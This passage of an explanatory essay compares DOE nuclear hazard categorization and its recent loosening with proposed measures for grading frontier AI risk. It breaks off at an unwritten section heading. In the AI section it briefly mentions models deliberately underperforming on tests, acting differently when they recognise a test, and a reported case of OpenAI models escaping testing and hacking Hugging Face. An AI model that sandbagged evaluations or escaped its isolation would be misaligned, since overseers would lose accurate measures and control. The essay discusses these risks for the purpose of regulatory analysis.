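DOE maintained throughout that its existing framework gave adequate protection and that the Safety Board's review contained no evidence of systemic or immediate safety problems. The review did not contain such evidence, but the staff had set out to evaluate documents and did not recalculate the categories of a sample of buildings, so they would probably have missed widespread under-classification even if it existed. Recategorizing a random sample of facilities Below HC-3 would be a better test and would give the first estimate of how often the category is wrong. As of March 2023, DOE had not yet written the new standard or drafted the change to the rule.

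### A limit in grams for a hazard that spills

A correct calculation can give the wrong grade if it measures the wrong thing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement science laboratory, had an accident involving this kind of error in Boulder, Colorado, in 2008. NIST uses radioactive material under NRC licenses, so DOE's hazard categories did not apply.

A team in Boulder was developing detectors that could identify nuclear material and wanted plutonium to test them. In January 2007 NIST's radiation safety committee agreed to a change in the Boulder license, and the NRC approved it in April. The license now allowed 15 grams of plutonium in "any solid, encapsulated form", with no more than 4 grams in each source. According to NIST (2008), the committee did not discuss any particular source or require specific controls. It assumed that the radiation safety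 officer in Boulder would speak up if the team proposed a source with substantially different properties.

The team ordered three sources from a DOE laboratory, each containing about a quarter of a gram of plutonium, a sixteenth of the limit for one source. The safety officer told the lead researcher that the purchase was "perfectly okay" because it was within the license. But the plutonium was a powder in a small glass bottle with a screw top, and the supplier doubted that this counted as encapsulated. The NRC answered that it had never defined the term, that the important word was "solid", and that the license allowed the purchase.

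Several people came close to identifying the hazard. The supplier advised the lead researcher to treat everything inside each source's cardboard tube as contaminated with loose plutonium, and to open the tube only in a glovebox. The safety officer was nervous that the team had not been trained to handle a bottle that could be opened, and suggested sealing the cap, but nobody did. NIST had a form that was supposed to trigger a hazard review and management approval before any purchase, but the officer filled it in only when the sources arrived, and the committee found no sign that a manager had seen it.

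The researchers removed the tubes and eventually the plastic bags inside them. On June 9, 2008, an untrained researcher broke a bottle, probably by knocking it against something while holding it up to a detector. The researcher handled the broken glass, walked out of the laboratory to report the problem, and washed plutonium down a sink into the sewer. The lead researcher then reopened the container holding the broken bottle to look inside, which may have spread more of the powder. NIST later acknowledged that people had been exposed to radiation and that this should never have happened.

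By DOE's method, the broken bottle held only about 1 percent of the HC-3 threshold. A small amount of loose plutonium can still endanger the people in the room, and a limit in grams is the same for powder in a glass bottle as for metal in a welded capsule.

The committee instead blamed a failure of NIST's safety management system, made worse by a casual research environment. An outside commission that reviewed NIST found that management had not provided the leadership to ensure a disciplined safety culture. Both explanations could be right even if the limit was a poor measure of the hazard. Trained staff could have used the same powder safely in a glovebox, but the limit gave nobody a reason to insist on one. The committee had also approved the license change it was reviewing, although it did criticize its own failure to attach suitable controls.

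The committee thought that breaking a larger source would probably have caused much more serious contamination. The team had first looked into sources about four times as large, including plutonium oxide, and the safety officer had said that the license covered these too. The team took the smaller ones because the supplier was not authorized to ship the larger.

The clearest warning was that the supplier advised using a glovebox, but the team planned to work at an open bench. The committee recommended stopping all research with radioactive materials in Boulder until each project had an approved work plan. It also proposed reviewing any new source, or new use of a source, that fell outside what it had already examined. Under that rule, a review would depend on whether the work was new as well as on how much material it used.

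### A hundredfold increase that nobody reviewed

Work at Texas Tech University began at a scale that the professors in charge considered acceptable, then exceeded that scale. The university had joined a research program on detecting explosives, funded by the Department of Homeland Security. Its chemists made small amounts of new compounds that terrorists might one day use. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, examined what went wrong.

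According to the Chemical Safety Board's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*, the professors had set a limit of 100 milligrams per compound. They told some students in person and assumed senior students would tell newer ones. None of the students the investigators interviewed knew of a strict 100-milligram limit. They thought they should use "very small amounts", which they took to mean 200 to 300 milligrams.

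In late 2009 two graduate students began making a nickel hydrazine perchlorate compound in batches of 50 to 300 milligrams. They needed enough for several tests and worried that separate batches might differ, so they decided to make one batch of about 10 grams (nobody weighed the product). This was 100 times the professors' limit and more than 30 times the students' own largest batch. The students did not consult the professors first, and no rule at any level of the university required them to.

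The students had noticed that small samples wet with water or hexane, a solvent, did not explode on impact, and they assumed that wetting would also make a larger amount safe. Nobody carried out a formal hazard evaluation. On January 7, 2010, the more senior student put about half the batch in a mortar, added hexane and broke up the clumps with a pestle. The student then took off their goggles and walked away, but came back without them to stir the compound once more, and it detonated. The student lost three fingers and suffered an eye injury and burns to the hands and face.

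The university's chemical safety plan followed a federal standard designed to protect laboratory workers from harmful exposures. It called for written procedures and prior approval for substances that cause cancer or birth defects, but not for explosives. The research agreement likewise required prior approval for some work involving human subjects, animals or recombinant DNA, but not for making explosives. As at NIST, people could follow the approval rules and still miss the main hazard.

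The professors had a clear warning about three years earlier, when a student in the same research groups mixed up units and made 30 grams of an explosive. When the student mentioned this at a meeting, a professor immediately divided the material into smaller, safer amounts. The student injured in the later explosion was working in the laboratory at the time and saw this happen. But nobody reported the incident outside the groups, and the laboratory still had no written limit.

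After the explosion, a safety board for the whole research program recommended a maximum of 500 milligrams, based on a Navy guideline that this amount can injure a person but not permanently. The Texas Tech professors set a stricter written limit of 50 milligrams for their own laboratories. The university's hazardous materials committee began reviewing research with explosives, and the Department of Homeland Security started requiring research safety plans from the universities it funded through such programs.

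A written limit also needs a rule for exceeding it. Without one, students have to judge when an increase is large enough to mention, and inexperienced people are the least able to do that. The investigators pointed to DOE's explosives manual as a model. It requires a contractor that wants an exemption from a mandatory requirement to ask in writing, an experienced engineer to review the request, and any approved request to include plans for controlling new risks.

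In 2020, the contractor at Hanford's effluent facility expected waste from a new treatment plant to push the facility into HC-3, so it took the safer course and planned to upgrade the facility before the plant started. According to DNFSB, DOE approved the new safety basis with conditions and let the facility keep running as Below HC-3 while the contractor implemented that basis. DNFSB reported that by May 2025 DOE had approved the facility's startup as HC-3.

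## When the rigor costs more than the hazard warrants

Too much rigor can make work less safe as well as slower. Qualified reviewers are scarce, and the time they spend on a nearly harmless building leaves them less time for dangerous ones. The federal field office at Los Alamos, for example, is understaffed.

Strict limits can also keep people working in worse buildings. If the newer dose data are right, PF-400's original plutonium limit was stricter than the hazard required. That limit may have kept the chemists longer in an older building where DOE now restricts operations.

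Needless paperwork can make people careless with the paperwork that matters. An engineer who has to describe precautions against a hazard the workplace doesn't have will probably conclude that nobody reads the document for its content, and may fill in the next form with as little interest. At NIST, the safety officer completed the hazard review form only after the plutonium had arrived, which is how people treat a form they see as a formality.

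The Department of Energy (DOE) cites protection against cold hands as an example of excessive caution in its worker safety rule, 10 CFR Part 851. The rule includes exposure limits written by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists. According to DOE's *Worker Safety and Health Requirements To Support Reform of Nuclear Reactor Testing* (2026), a proposal to loosen the rule, these limits call for warm air jets, radiant heaters or warm plates when somebody does fine work with bare hands for more than 10 to 20 minutes below 60.8 °F. That temperature is ordinary at Idaho National Laboratory, where DOE tests reactors.

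DOE lists savings among the benefits of its proposal but gives no figure. PF-400's move to HC-3 shows how much staff time a higher category can take. It doesn't show that the time was excessive, because the move let the building hold ten times as much plutonium.

Showing that a requirement is wasteful means comparing the effort it takes with the problems it catches. DOE had this kind of evidence from surveys of past determinations when it dropped the "margin of safety" test in 2020. Contractors could easily collect more by recording how many hours each review takes and whether it changed anything.

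### Asking what changed

The cost objection can be valid for some requirements and a pretext for removing others. Checking the record for a hazard factor that has changed helps to distinguish the two. For example, the facility might hold less material, run at lower power or have only a few months left to operate.

A reduction in rigor should also be acceptable if new evidence shows that the hazard was always smaller than the rule assumed, or if another rule still in force does the same job. A deadline does not justify a reduction, because it makes the reduction more useful without making an accident any less severe. DOE's old guidance did not let contractors use the mission to justify reducing rigor for the same reason.

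An organization should record its reason for reducing rigor before the reduction takes effect, because it is easy to find a reason afterward. The reduction should apply only where that reason holds. If the plutonium in one room is in a form that hardly disperses, that justifies less rigor in that room but not across the rest of the site.

### Reactors by the Fourth of July

DOE's recent changes are a good case for applying this test. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14301, which blamed "overregulated complacency" for the decline of American reactor development. It gave DOE 90 days to start revising its rules to "significantly expedite" the approval of advanced reactors. It also created the Reactor Pilot Program, under which DOE was to approve at least three privately built test reactors, with the goal of each reaching criticality (a self-sustaining chain reaction) by July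 4, 2026.

NPR (2026) reported that about ten startups joined, backed by billions of dollars in private capital. The NRC, which normally licenses commercial reactors, had only a consulting role. *Nuclear regulators spell out role in DOE, Pentagon reactor reviews* (Camacho, 2026) describes guidance under which NRC staff could observe DOE's reviews, ask questions and submit input.

Reviewers were in short supply here too. DOE's Office of Nuclear Energy, which runs the program, asked universities for volunteers to help speed up its safety reviews, according to NPR (2025). By January 2026, about 30 DOE experts and a dozen on loan from the NRC were reviewing 11 designs, or roughly four people per design. Each company also had a "Concierge Team" to keep its application moving, according to Brumfiel's NPR investigation, *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026).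 Its members reported directly to the Secretary of Energy, so a reviewer who wanted more time could face pressure from the department's leadership.

DOE beat its target, with four reactors reaching criticality by July 4. Antares Nuclear's Mark-0 was first, according to DOE, which announced in June that Valar Atomics' Ward 250 had followed (Department of Energy, 2026). Deployable Energy's Unity was third (Patel, 2026, *Deployable Energy's Unity Nuclear Reactor Achieves Criticality at INL*), and Aalo Atomics' reactor was fourth (Patel, 2026, *Aalo Atomics' Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL*). Kathryn Huff, a former head of the Office of Nuclear Energy, had told Brumfiel that research reactors usually take at least two years to build once construction starts.

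The Antares and Valar tests ran at "zero power", which means that the chain reaction produced almost no heat. This reduces the hazard because the radioactive waste that builds up in a reactor's fuel is roughly proportional to the energy the reactor has produced. A reactor that runs at 10 watts for ten hours produces 100 watt-hours. One that runs at 10 megawatts for 30 days produces 7.2 billion watt-hours and about 70 million times as much of this waste. A power surge in the first reactor could still injure people nearby, but there would be far less waste to spread over the neighborhood.

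DOE could therefore have justified lighter requirements for short tests at very low power and tightened them as each company raised power. Instead, the executive order set a date, and DOE wrote one set of requirements for the whole program.

### The rewritten orders

DOE's internal directives, called orders, rank below regulations such as Part 830, and DOE can change them without public comment. Over the fall and winter of 2025, officials rewrote more than a dozen of them for the program's reactors. By Brumfiel's count, they cut over 750 pages, about two-thirds of the total.

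| Subject | Earlier orders | New orders |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation doses | Keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, even below the legal limit | No such requirement |
| Critical safety systems | One designated engineer responsible for each | No such requirement |
| Radioactive discharges to public sewers | Prohibited, with limited exceptions | "Should be avoided" |
| Protecting water supplies | Use the best available technology | No such requirement |
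| Security | Seven directives, over 500 pages | One order, 23 pages |
| Radioactive waste | A 59-page manual | A 25-page order that keeps some of the manual |

The page count alone proves little, because the security directives appear to account for well over half of the cut, and some of their contents, such as procedures for shootings by guards, have little to do with reactor accidents. Idaho National Laboratory's *Modernizing Regulation for Advanced Nuclear Energy* gives DOE's case, which is that the old requirements made sites report the same information several times and analyze low-risk structures as thoroughly as high-risk ones. If so, those requirements were worth cutting. Analyzing a low-risk structure like a high-risk one also goes against the graded approach, so following Part 830 properly would have solved part of the problem.

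The laboratory also maintains that the changes "don't remove safety requirements or lower standards". That is hard to reconcile with the sewer rule, which went from a ban to advice even though nothing about sewers or radioactivity had changed. Tison Campbell, a former NRC lawyer, warned that a company relying on the looser wording might break the Clean Water Act, which still applies.

The security a reactor needs depends on what could be stolen from it, so one with low-enriched fuel may not need hundreds of pages of guard requirements. But Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told Brumfiel that several of the new designs use more highly enriched uranium, a more attractive target for theft. A graded reduction would have kept the detailed rules for those designs.

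The dose requirement, known as ALARA, is harder to judge. Huff thinks it is worth reconsidering because organizations have often applied it beyond what is "reasonable". Emily Caffrey, a health physicist, agreed that lowering doses had cost the industry money but did not think it had been a great problem. Campbell explained that without ALARA, companies could install less concrete shielding and give workers longer shifts.

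In January 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright approved ending ALARA, citing the economic burden and "available scientific evidence". Evidence that low doses do less harm than regulators assumed would pass the test, since it concerns the size of the hazard. However, the orders Brumfiel obtained suggest that officials had already begun removing ALARA by August 2025. The NRC has since proposed dropping the principle as well, after 50 years, according to ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026).

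DOE shared the new orders with the companies but did not make them public until after Brumfiel's investigation. In NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026), the department described the early copies as part of an "iterative effort" to speed up reviews while maintaining safety, though the copies NPR had seen were marked "Approved". Christopher Hanson, who chaired the NRC until 2025, doubted that the cuts would save much time, because detailed requirements tell contractors how to comply. The program met its deadline, but it is unclear how much the new orders contributed.

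### Welding, chemicals and cold hands

DOE cannot rewrite Part 851 so quietly, because it is a federal regulation. In January 2026 it published the proposal containing the cold-hands example, with a new section, 851.46, for contractors under the Office of Nuclear Energy. The section would make these changes:

- DOE would no longer have to approve each contractor's worker safety program.
- The hygienists' exposure limits would no longer apply, nor would certain standards for respirators and welding. Contractors would still follow the rules of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which cover most private workplaces.
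- Detailed requirements on subjects such as fire protection, pressure safety and electrical safety would become guidance.
- Local DOE officials, instead of an under secretary, could approve exceptions.
- Enforcement staff would have to consult a local official, or the one who approves the safety basis, before acting.

DOE called the standards "overly conservative" compared with OSHA's. Some of its complaints are fair. Part 851 cites particular editions of standards, some more than ten years old, and contractors cannot switch to newer ones. DOE also objected that contractors had to write about subjects irrelevant to their work.

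AIHA (2026), the professional association for industrial hygienists, accepted several of these points but proposed narrower remedies. DOE could update the editions, as it did in 2017, or accept a newer one when a contractor documents that it protects workers at least as well. It could also state more clearly which subjects apply to whom. Part 851 already allows exceptions, called variances, for unusual local conditions. DOE has granted them at several laboratories, and Idaho could have asked for one for the cold.

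AIHA also noted that DOE had adopted the hygienists' limits partly to fill gaps where OSHA has none. DOE's reasoning fails the test here because Part 851 deals mostly with ordinary industrial hazards, and welding fumes are just as harmful when the welder is building a small reactor. The new section would also cover everything the operating contractor does at Idaho National Laboratory, whether or not it involves a new reactor. DOE told the public that it had limited the proposal to one office because the executive order affected only that office and imposed a tight timeline, so the boundary is not based on hazard.

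AIHA argued against weakening protections by citing an injury and illness rate of 0.2 cases per 100 workers in nuclear power generation, compared with 2.3 in private industry. But commercial nuclear plants achieved that rate under OSHA's rules without Part 851, which supports DOE's view that those rules can be enough. The comparison is weak evidence for either position, because experienced crews at established plants face different risks from a startup building its first reactor.

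The United Steelworkers, whose members work at DOE sites, supported new reactors but feared higher exposures. The union cited workers at DOE's Paducah site in Kentucky who had been breathing nitrogen dioxide and manganese fumes from cutting and welding (Barber, 2026, *USW wants to ensure worker protections don't slip in advanced reactors*). The proposal would not apply at Paducah because it is a cleanup site under a different DOE office, but building reactors also involves cutting and welding metal.

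### The variance that came first

The change took effect before the public could comment on it. In December 2025 the Office of Nuclear Energy asked for a variance that would let its contractors follow the proposed section immediately. DOE's acting under secretary approved the request on January 5, 2026, 16 days before DOE published the proposal. The variance covers 12 named companies, future companies, and the contractor that runs Idaho National Laboratory.

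The memo in the Department of Energy's *Request for Variance to 10 CFR 851 Requirements* (2026) acknowledged that some people might see the variance as "circumventing the public comment requirement". It replied that Part 851 expressly permits variances and that the new flexibility would shift attention from bureaucratic compliance to safety. The application gave speed as a reason, calling the variance "necessary to meet the President's objectives".

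To qualify, the Office of Nuclear Energy had to show that workers would be as safe as before. It mainly cited expected benefits such as flexibility, agility and collaboration. It also argued that DOE's approval of a contractor's plan "does not affect the quality of the submittal". The federal review of PF-400 suggests otherwise, since it found maintenance problems after the contractor's own team had already looked. DOE's safety office recommended approval on condition that the Office of Nuclear Energy keep workplaces as safe as the old standards would have, which made the office responsible for checking the effects of its own request while it faced a deadline.

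The only specific argument about hazard is again the one about cold, and it applies to only part of the variance. Workers in Idaho may be used to low temperatures, but the variance also covers sites in Texas, Tennessee and South Carolina, and it drops limits on chemicals as well as cold.

NNSA soon made the same arguments in its *Application for Permanent Variance to Title 10 Code of Federal Regulations* (2026). It requested nearly the same relief for nuclear weapons sites, including Los Alamos, and added standards for lasers and electrical work to the list. Much of the justification repeats the earlier application word for word. A bomb assembly plant in Texas and a test reactor in Idaho have different hazards, so text that fits both is probably too general to describe either. NNSA also cited a policy of tailoring requirements to the hazard and to "available mitigations", but DOE's categorization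 method forbids counting mitigations in this way.

DOE extended the comment period on the proposal to March 23 at the request of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. In mid-July 2026, eCFR's *Worker Safety and Health Program* still ended at section 851.45, so the new section was not yet in force. The delay makes little practical difference to the companies, because DOE's *Variance to 10 CFR 851 for Office of Nuclear Energy* lets them follow the proposed text in the meantime.

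### Why Part 830 stayed

The companies still have to analyze their reactors' hazards. NPR reported that Antares and Radiant Industries had completed preliminary documented safety analyses by late February 2026. In May 2026, DOE proposed expiry dates for many of its other regulations, but not for Part 830. Most of those regulations would lapse after a year unless DOE extended them, but parts that protect DOE's personnel, facilities and materials would have five years.

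An expiry date ends a rule after a set time, even if the hazard hasn't changed. The Department of Energy (DOE) promised to ask the public about costs and benefits before letting any rule lapse. But DOE exempted Part 830 from expiry to protect the accident liability system, not because plutonium and reactors remain dangerous (Department of Energy, 2026). That reason would disappear if Congress changed the liability system, even if the hazards stayed the same.

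DOE's decisions on test reactors may soon affect commercial licensing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's final rule, *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*, lets a company applying for a commercial license use DOE's earlier authorization of its design to help demonstrate safety. This avoids repeating sound work. But a commercial reactor may run for decades at full power, so an analysis that was proportionate for a brief test at zero power would need to be redone wherever it relied on the low power or short run.

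## Choosing a measure and grades for AI development

The operator of a test reactor can measure its power and fuel, but developers of artificial intelligence (AI), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have no obvious equivalent. Their models are large sets of numbers, called parameters, that a computer adjusts during training until the model can predict text and carry out tasks. Nobody can determine a model's potential for harm by inspecting its parameters, so companies and legislators have had to choose a substitute measure. The main candidates are the computation used in training, the model's abilities in tests, the tools and networks it can reach, and the size of its developer.

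California set criteria for such a measure in SB 53, its 2025 law on the most advanced ("frontier") models. The law requires an annual review of its definitions, with the first report due by January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The California Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell before training whether the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

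| Measure | Known before training? | Simple? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly, from the planned run | Yes, once everyone agrees what to count | Partly, from records of chips and running time |
| Measured capability | No | No | Yes, if they get full access to the model |
| Tools and networks | Only as a plan, which can change any day | No | Only by inspecting the developer's systems |
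| Developer's revenue | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the company's accounts |

Revenue meets these criteria best but is the worst guide to danger. The Department of Energy (DOE) instead started by asking how much harm a given quantity could do.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP. More of it has generally produced more capable models, and a developer has to plan for it in advance because the chips are expensive. Several laws therefore use it:

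- **EU AI Act.** Under Article 51, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.
- **California SB 53.** A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European figure. As the National Law Review explains, a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts such a training run, before it has a finished model.
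- **New York RAISE Act.** This law takes effect on January 1, 2027. After amendments in 2026, it follows California's 10²⁶ line.
- **Illinois SB 315.** This law also takes effect at the start of 2027 and reserves its heaviest duties for "large frontier developers".

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three state laws, which all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

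#### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. "Active" matters because many models use only some of their parameters for each token. For every token, the computer does about two operations per active parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. The total is therefore roughly:

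6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is more than three times the European threshold but 36 percent of the threshold in California and New York. The model is therefore presumed to pose systemic risk under EU law but is not a frontier model under California law.

The calculation covers only pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as coding problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. SB 53 counts this computation too. Writing each token takes about two operations per parameter and learning from it takes six, so 10 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning would add 8 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The total would nearly double, to 6.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, without crossing another threshold. The developer would need more than 20 trillion tokens of reinforcement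 learning to pass 10²⁶ FLOP.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one, takes the total in the other direction. Say the developer has its model write 5 trillion tokens and trains a new model with 40 billion active parameters on them:

1. Writing the tokens takes 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
2. Training the small model takes 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
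3. The total is 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about half the European line.

A small model distilled from a large one may inherit much of its ability and still fall below every threshold. A recital to the EU AI Act includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data in a model's total, but does not mention the computation used to train the model that generated the data. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this gap by also covering models distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

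None of the thresholds includes computation at the time of use. A 1,000-token answer from the large model takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. If a user lets it make 100 attempts at a hard problem, each 100,000 tokens long, and keeps the best, the attempts take 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, ten thousand times as much. The model may then solve problems it would otherwise have failed, though its training compute is still 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

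#### A line that models can slip under

A developer can stay below a compute line without cheating, because training methods keep improving. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks this as "software efficiency", which means reaching the same capability with less compute. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, a developer could match the example model with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year and 4 × 10²⁴ after two, which is below the European line.

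California's threshold may already be too high. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion (backslashN, 2026), so those models are not frontier models under SB 53. Anthropic can still be a frontier developer if any of its models took more, and one participant guessed that its largest ones did. But a company that trained only the smaller ones would fall outside the law.

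Researchers were already debating compute thresholds in 2024. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended them as the best single filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, but warned against using them alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. The machine learning researcher Sara Hooker called the thresholds shortsighted because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Anthropic's disclosure is good evidence for Hooker's argument. It weakens Heim and Koessler's less, since a filter set at 10²⁵ would probably still catch many of these models, though the threshold would have to be lowered repeatedly.

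### Measured capability

Testing what a model can do is closer to measuring the hazard. SB 53 leaves the choice of tests and standards to developers, and the largest companies had already written their own. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. Companies often revise these thresholds, so it matters which version is being discussed.

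| | Biological and chemical weapons | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic**, Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 | Lower threshold: helping people with a basic technical background make known weapons. Higher threshold: helping make new ones | Automating or dramatically speeding up the work of top research teams |
| **OpenAI**, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | "High": helping novices create known threats. "Critical": enabling experts to create highly dangerous new ones | "High": worth as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher. "Critical": fully automated AI research |
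| **Google DeepMind**, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Helping people with low to medium resources enough to add severe harm | Speeding up AI progress well beyond its historical rate, or automating the work of any Google team that improves AI |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind has another for harmful manipulation, which a model reaches when it is good enough at changing people's beliefs and behavior to cause severe harm.

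All three companies begin with a way that people could get hurt, as DOE did, but none attaches a number that an outsider could check. "Meaningful" help and "novice" are open to interpretation, so two careful teams could test the same model and put it in different grades.

Capability indexes combine the results of many tests into one number, but they measure general ability, not danger. The scale is also partly a convention, so a rise from 130 to 140 shows that a model has improved, but not that its potential for harm has grown by a thirteenth, or by the same amount as it would in a rise from 140 to 150.

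A developer can run the decisive tests only once it has a trained model. By then it has already paid for the training, and its staff may be using early versions of the model. It is still unclear whether anyone can reliably predict dangerous abilities before training.

Capability results are also easy to lower. A tester can allow the model fewer attempts, give it poor instructions or leave out software it would have in real use. A developer could deliberately train the model to do badly on the relevant questions, and some models may recognize a test and behave differently. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and some add filters that block the answers. These are controls, so a tester who follows DOE's rule against counting controls should measure the unmitigated hazard on a version of the model without them.

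### Access to tools and networks

A model that can only write text to a person needs that person's help to do damage. If it can run programs, send email and log in to other computers, it can act directly. A model's access is therefore rather like DOE's release fraction, since both affect how much of the hazard gets out.

Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists the tools a model can use among the factors the European Commission may consider when deciding whether a model below 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. None of the American laws sets a threshold based on access.

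A model's limited access to tools and the internet would be a poor basis for a low grade, because a developer can change that access in minutes. Connecting a model to the internet changes the hazard without any retraining. Customers can also connect a model to tools its developer never considered, and anyone who downloads its parameters can connect it to whatever they like.

Isolation can also fail. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI's models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. If OpenAI had graded those models assuming they could not reach outside computers, the grade would have been wrong.

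By DOE's reasoning, a locked-down network is a control, so the grade should assume the model can escape it. Access could still raise a grade, because a moderately capable model with the passwords to a hospital's computers deserves more analysis than the same model on an isolated laptop.

### The size of the developer

California's heaviest duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those that have passed the compute threshold and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. A developer that meets only the compute threshold has lighter reporting duties, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. New York uses the same $500 million figure.

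Revenue does not measure hazard, though it is a reasonable guide to how much paperwork a company can afford and perhaps to how many people use its products. A startup with $3 billion from investors and no sales could train the most dangerous model in the country and still avoid the heavier duties. Because the law uses revenue from the preceding year, a company that first earns $600 million in 2027 does not become a large developer until 2028. Counting affiliates' revenue stops a company from avoiding the duties by simply putting the model in a subsidiary that earns nothing, but the company could probably still have an independent partner do the training.

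DOE's seven factors don't allow a contractor to do less analysis because it is small. A building with two kilograms of plutonium is HC-2 even if the contractor has little money. Legislators have a fair reason to consider company size, since they don't want to overburden small companies, but subsidized testing would serve the same purpose without giving a dangerous model a low grade. The EU AI Act measures size by the model's reach. Under Annex XIII, regulators presume a high impact on the EU market once a developer has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. That number is a better guide than revenue to how far a fault could spread, though it misses models kept for internal use.

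### Screening by compute, then testing

These measures could be combined by following DOE's two steps, with compute used for the initial screening and capability testing for the final categorization.

The European law already works somewhat like this. A developer whose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP may argue under Article 52 that the model exceptionally does not pose systemic risk, much as a DOE contractor can ask for a downgrade. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. That power is valuable, and DOE's standard has no equivalent for facilities that screen as Below HC-3.

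SB 53 has the same weakness as DOE's method. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP is outside the definition whatever it can do, and no official can bring it in. The state can change the definition only by passing a new law, and the change would apply to everyone.

An AI developer that adopted the two steps voluntarily could avoid this by letting any one measure trigger testing. It might test every model above 10²⁵ FLOP, every model distilled from one that had already reached a capability threshold, and every model about to get access to important systems. It would then test the distilled model in the example, despite its 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer would also test some harmless models, so the first round should use few resources.

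### No dose behind the number

The comparison with DOE fails most seriously at the threshold. DOE calculated its HC-2 threshold of 67.6 curies for plutonium-239 by working back from a dose of 1 rem. People can dispute each factor in that calculation, as the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's staff did with the dose coefficient, and work out how much the threshold should change.

No accepted formula links the compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to any amount of harm. The threshold appeared in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and California kept it in SB 53. That law is meant to prevent catastrophic risks, which the Assembly's analysis describes as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but nobody derived the threshold from those figures.

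A first attempt at a derivation might look like this:

added deaths per year = attempts per year × increase in the chance of success × deaths per success

Suppose that 100 people a year try to make a biological weapon, that a model raises each one's chance of success by 0.09 percentage points, and that each success kills 10,000 people. The model would then cause an expected 900 deaths a year. All three inputs are invented, and real estimates of each could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. If all three were too high by that much, the true figure would be about one death a year, and if all three were too low, it would be 900,000. California's figure of 50 deaths is inside that range, so the calculation can't show whether the model is above or below it. The formula also doesn't include compute, so grading models by FLOP would require a second formula to convert FLOP into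 the increase in the chance of success. That second formula would change whenever training methods improved, whereas a gram of plutonium-239 is almost exactly as radioactive now as it was in 1992.

DOE's sum of ratios has no good counterpart for AI either. It works because doses add up, so half a threshold of cobalt plus half a threshold of tritium equals one full threshold. Three models trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP each use 1.08 × 10²⁶ in total, but they do not necessarily have the abilities of one model trained with that much. Adding up the compute of a developer's models would be meaningless, and counting the models separately, as the laws do, misses dangers that come from using several together.

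Compute thresholds are still useful if people treat them as rough guesses about where to look for hazards. They warrant less confidence than a DOE contractor can place in a threshold quantity, and a model trained with 36 percent of the threshold compute does not necessarily have 36 percent of the hazard.

### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers compare models by another measure, how well the models predict text. Its chief scientist argued for this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and published the company's own measurements to start the comparison. On November 30 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called on developers to agree on limits to how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards required before each step up, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

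To measure perplexity, a tester gives the model text that it has not seen and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The average is the loss:

loss = −(1 ÷ number of tokens) × sum of ln(probability of each correct token)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options. Lower values of either measure mean better prediction.

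Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it falls when training methods improve as well as when developers use more chips. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. Under the proposal, developers would agree on a limit, based on perplexity "and other measurements", and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a specific milestone.

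#### Anthropic's reply

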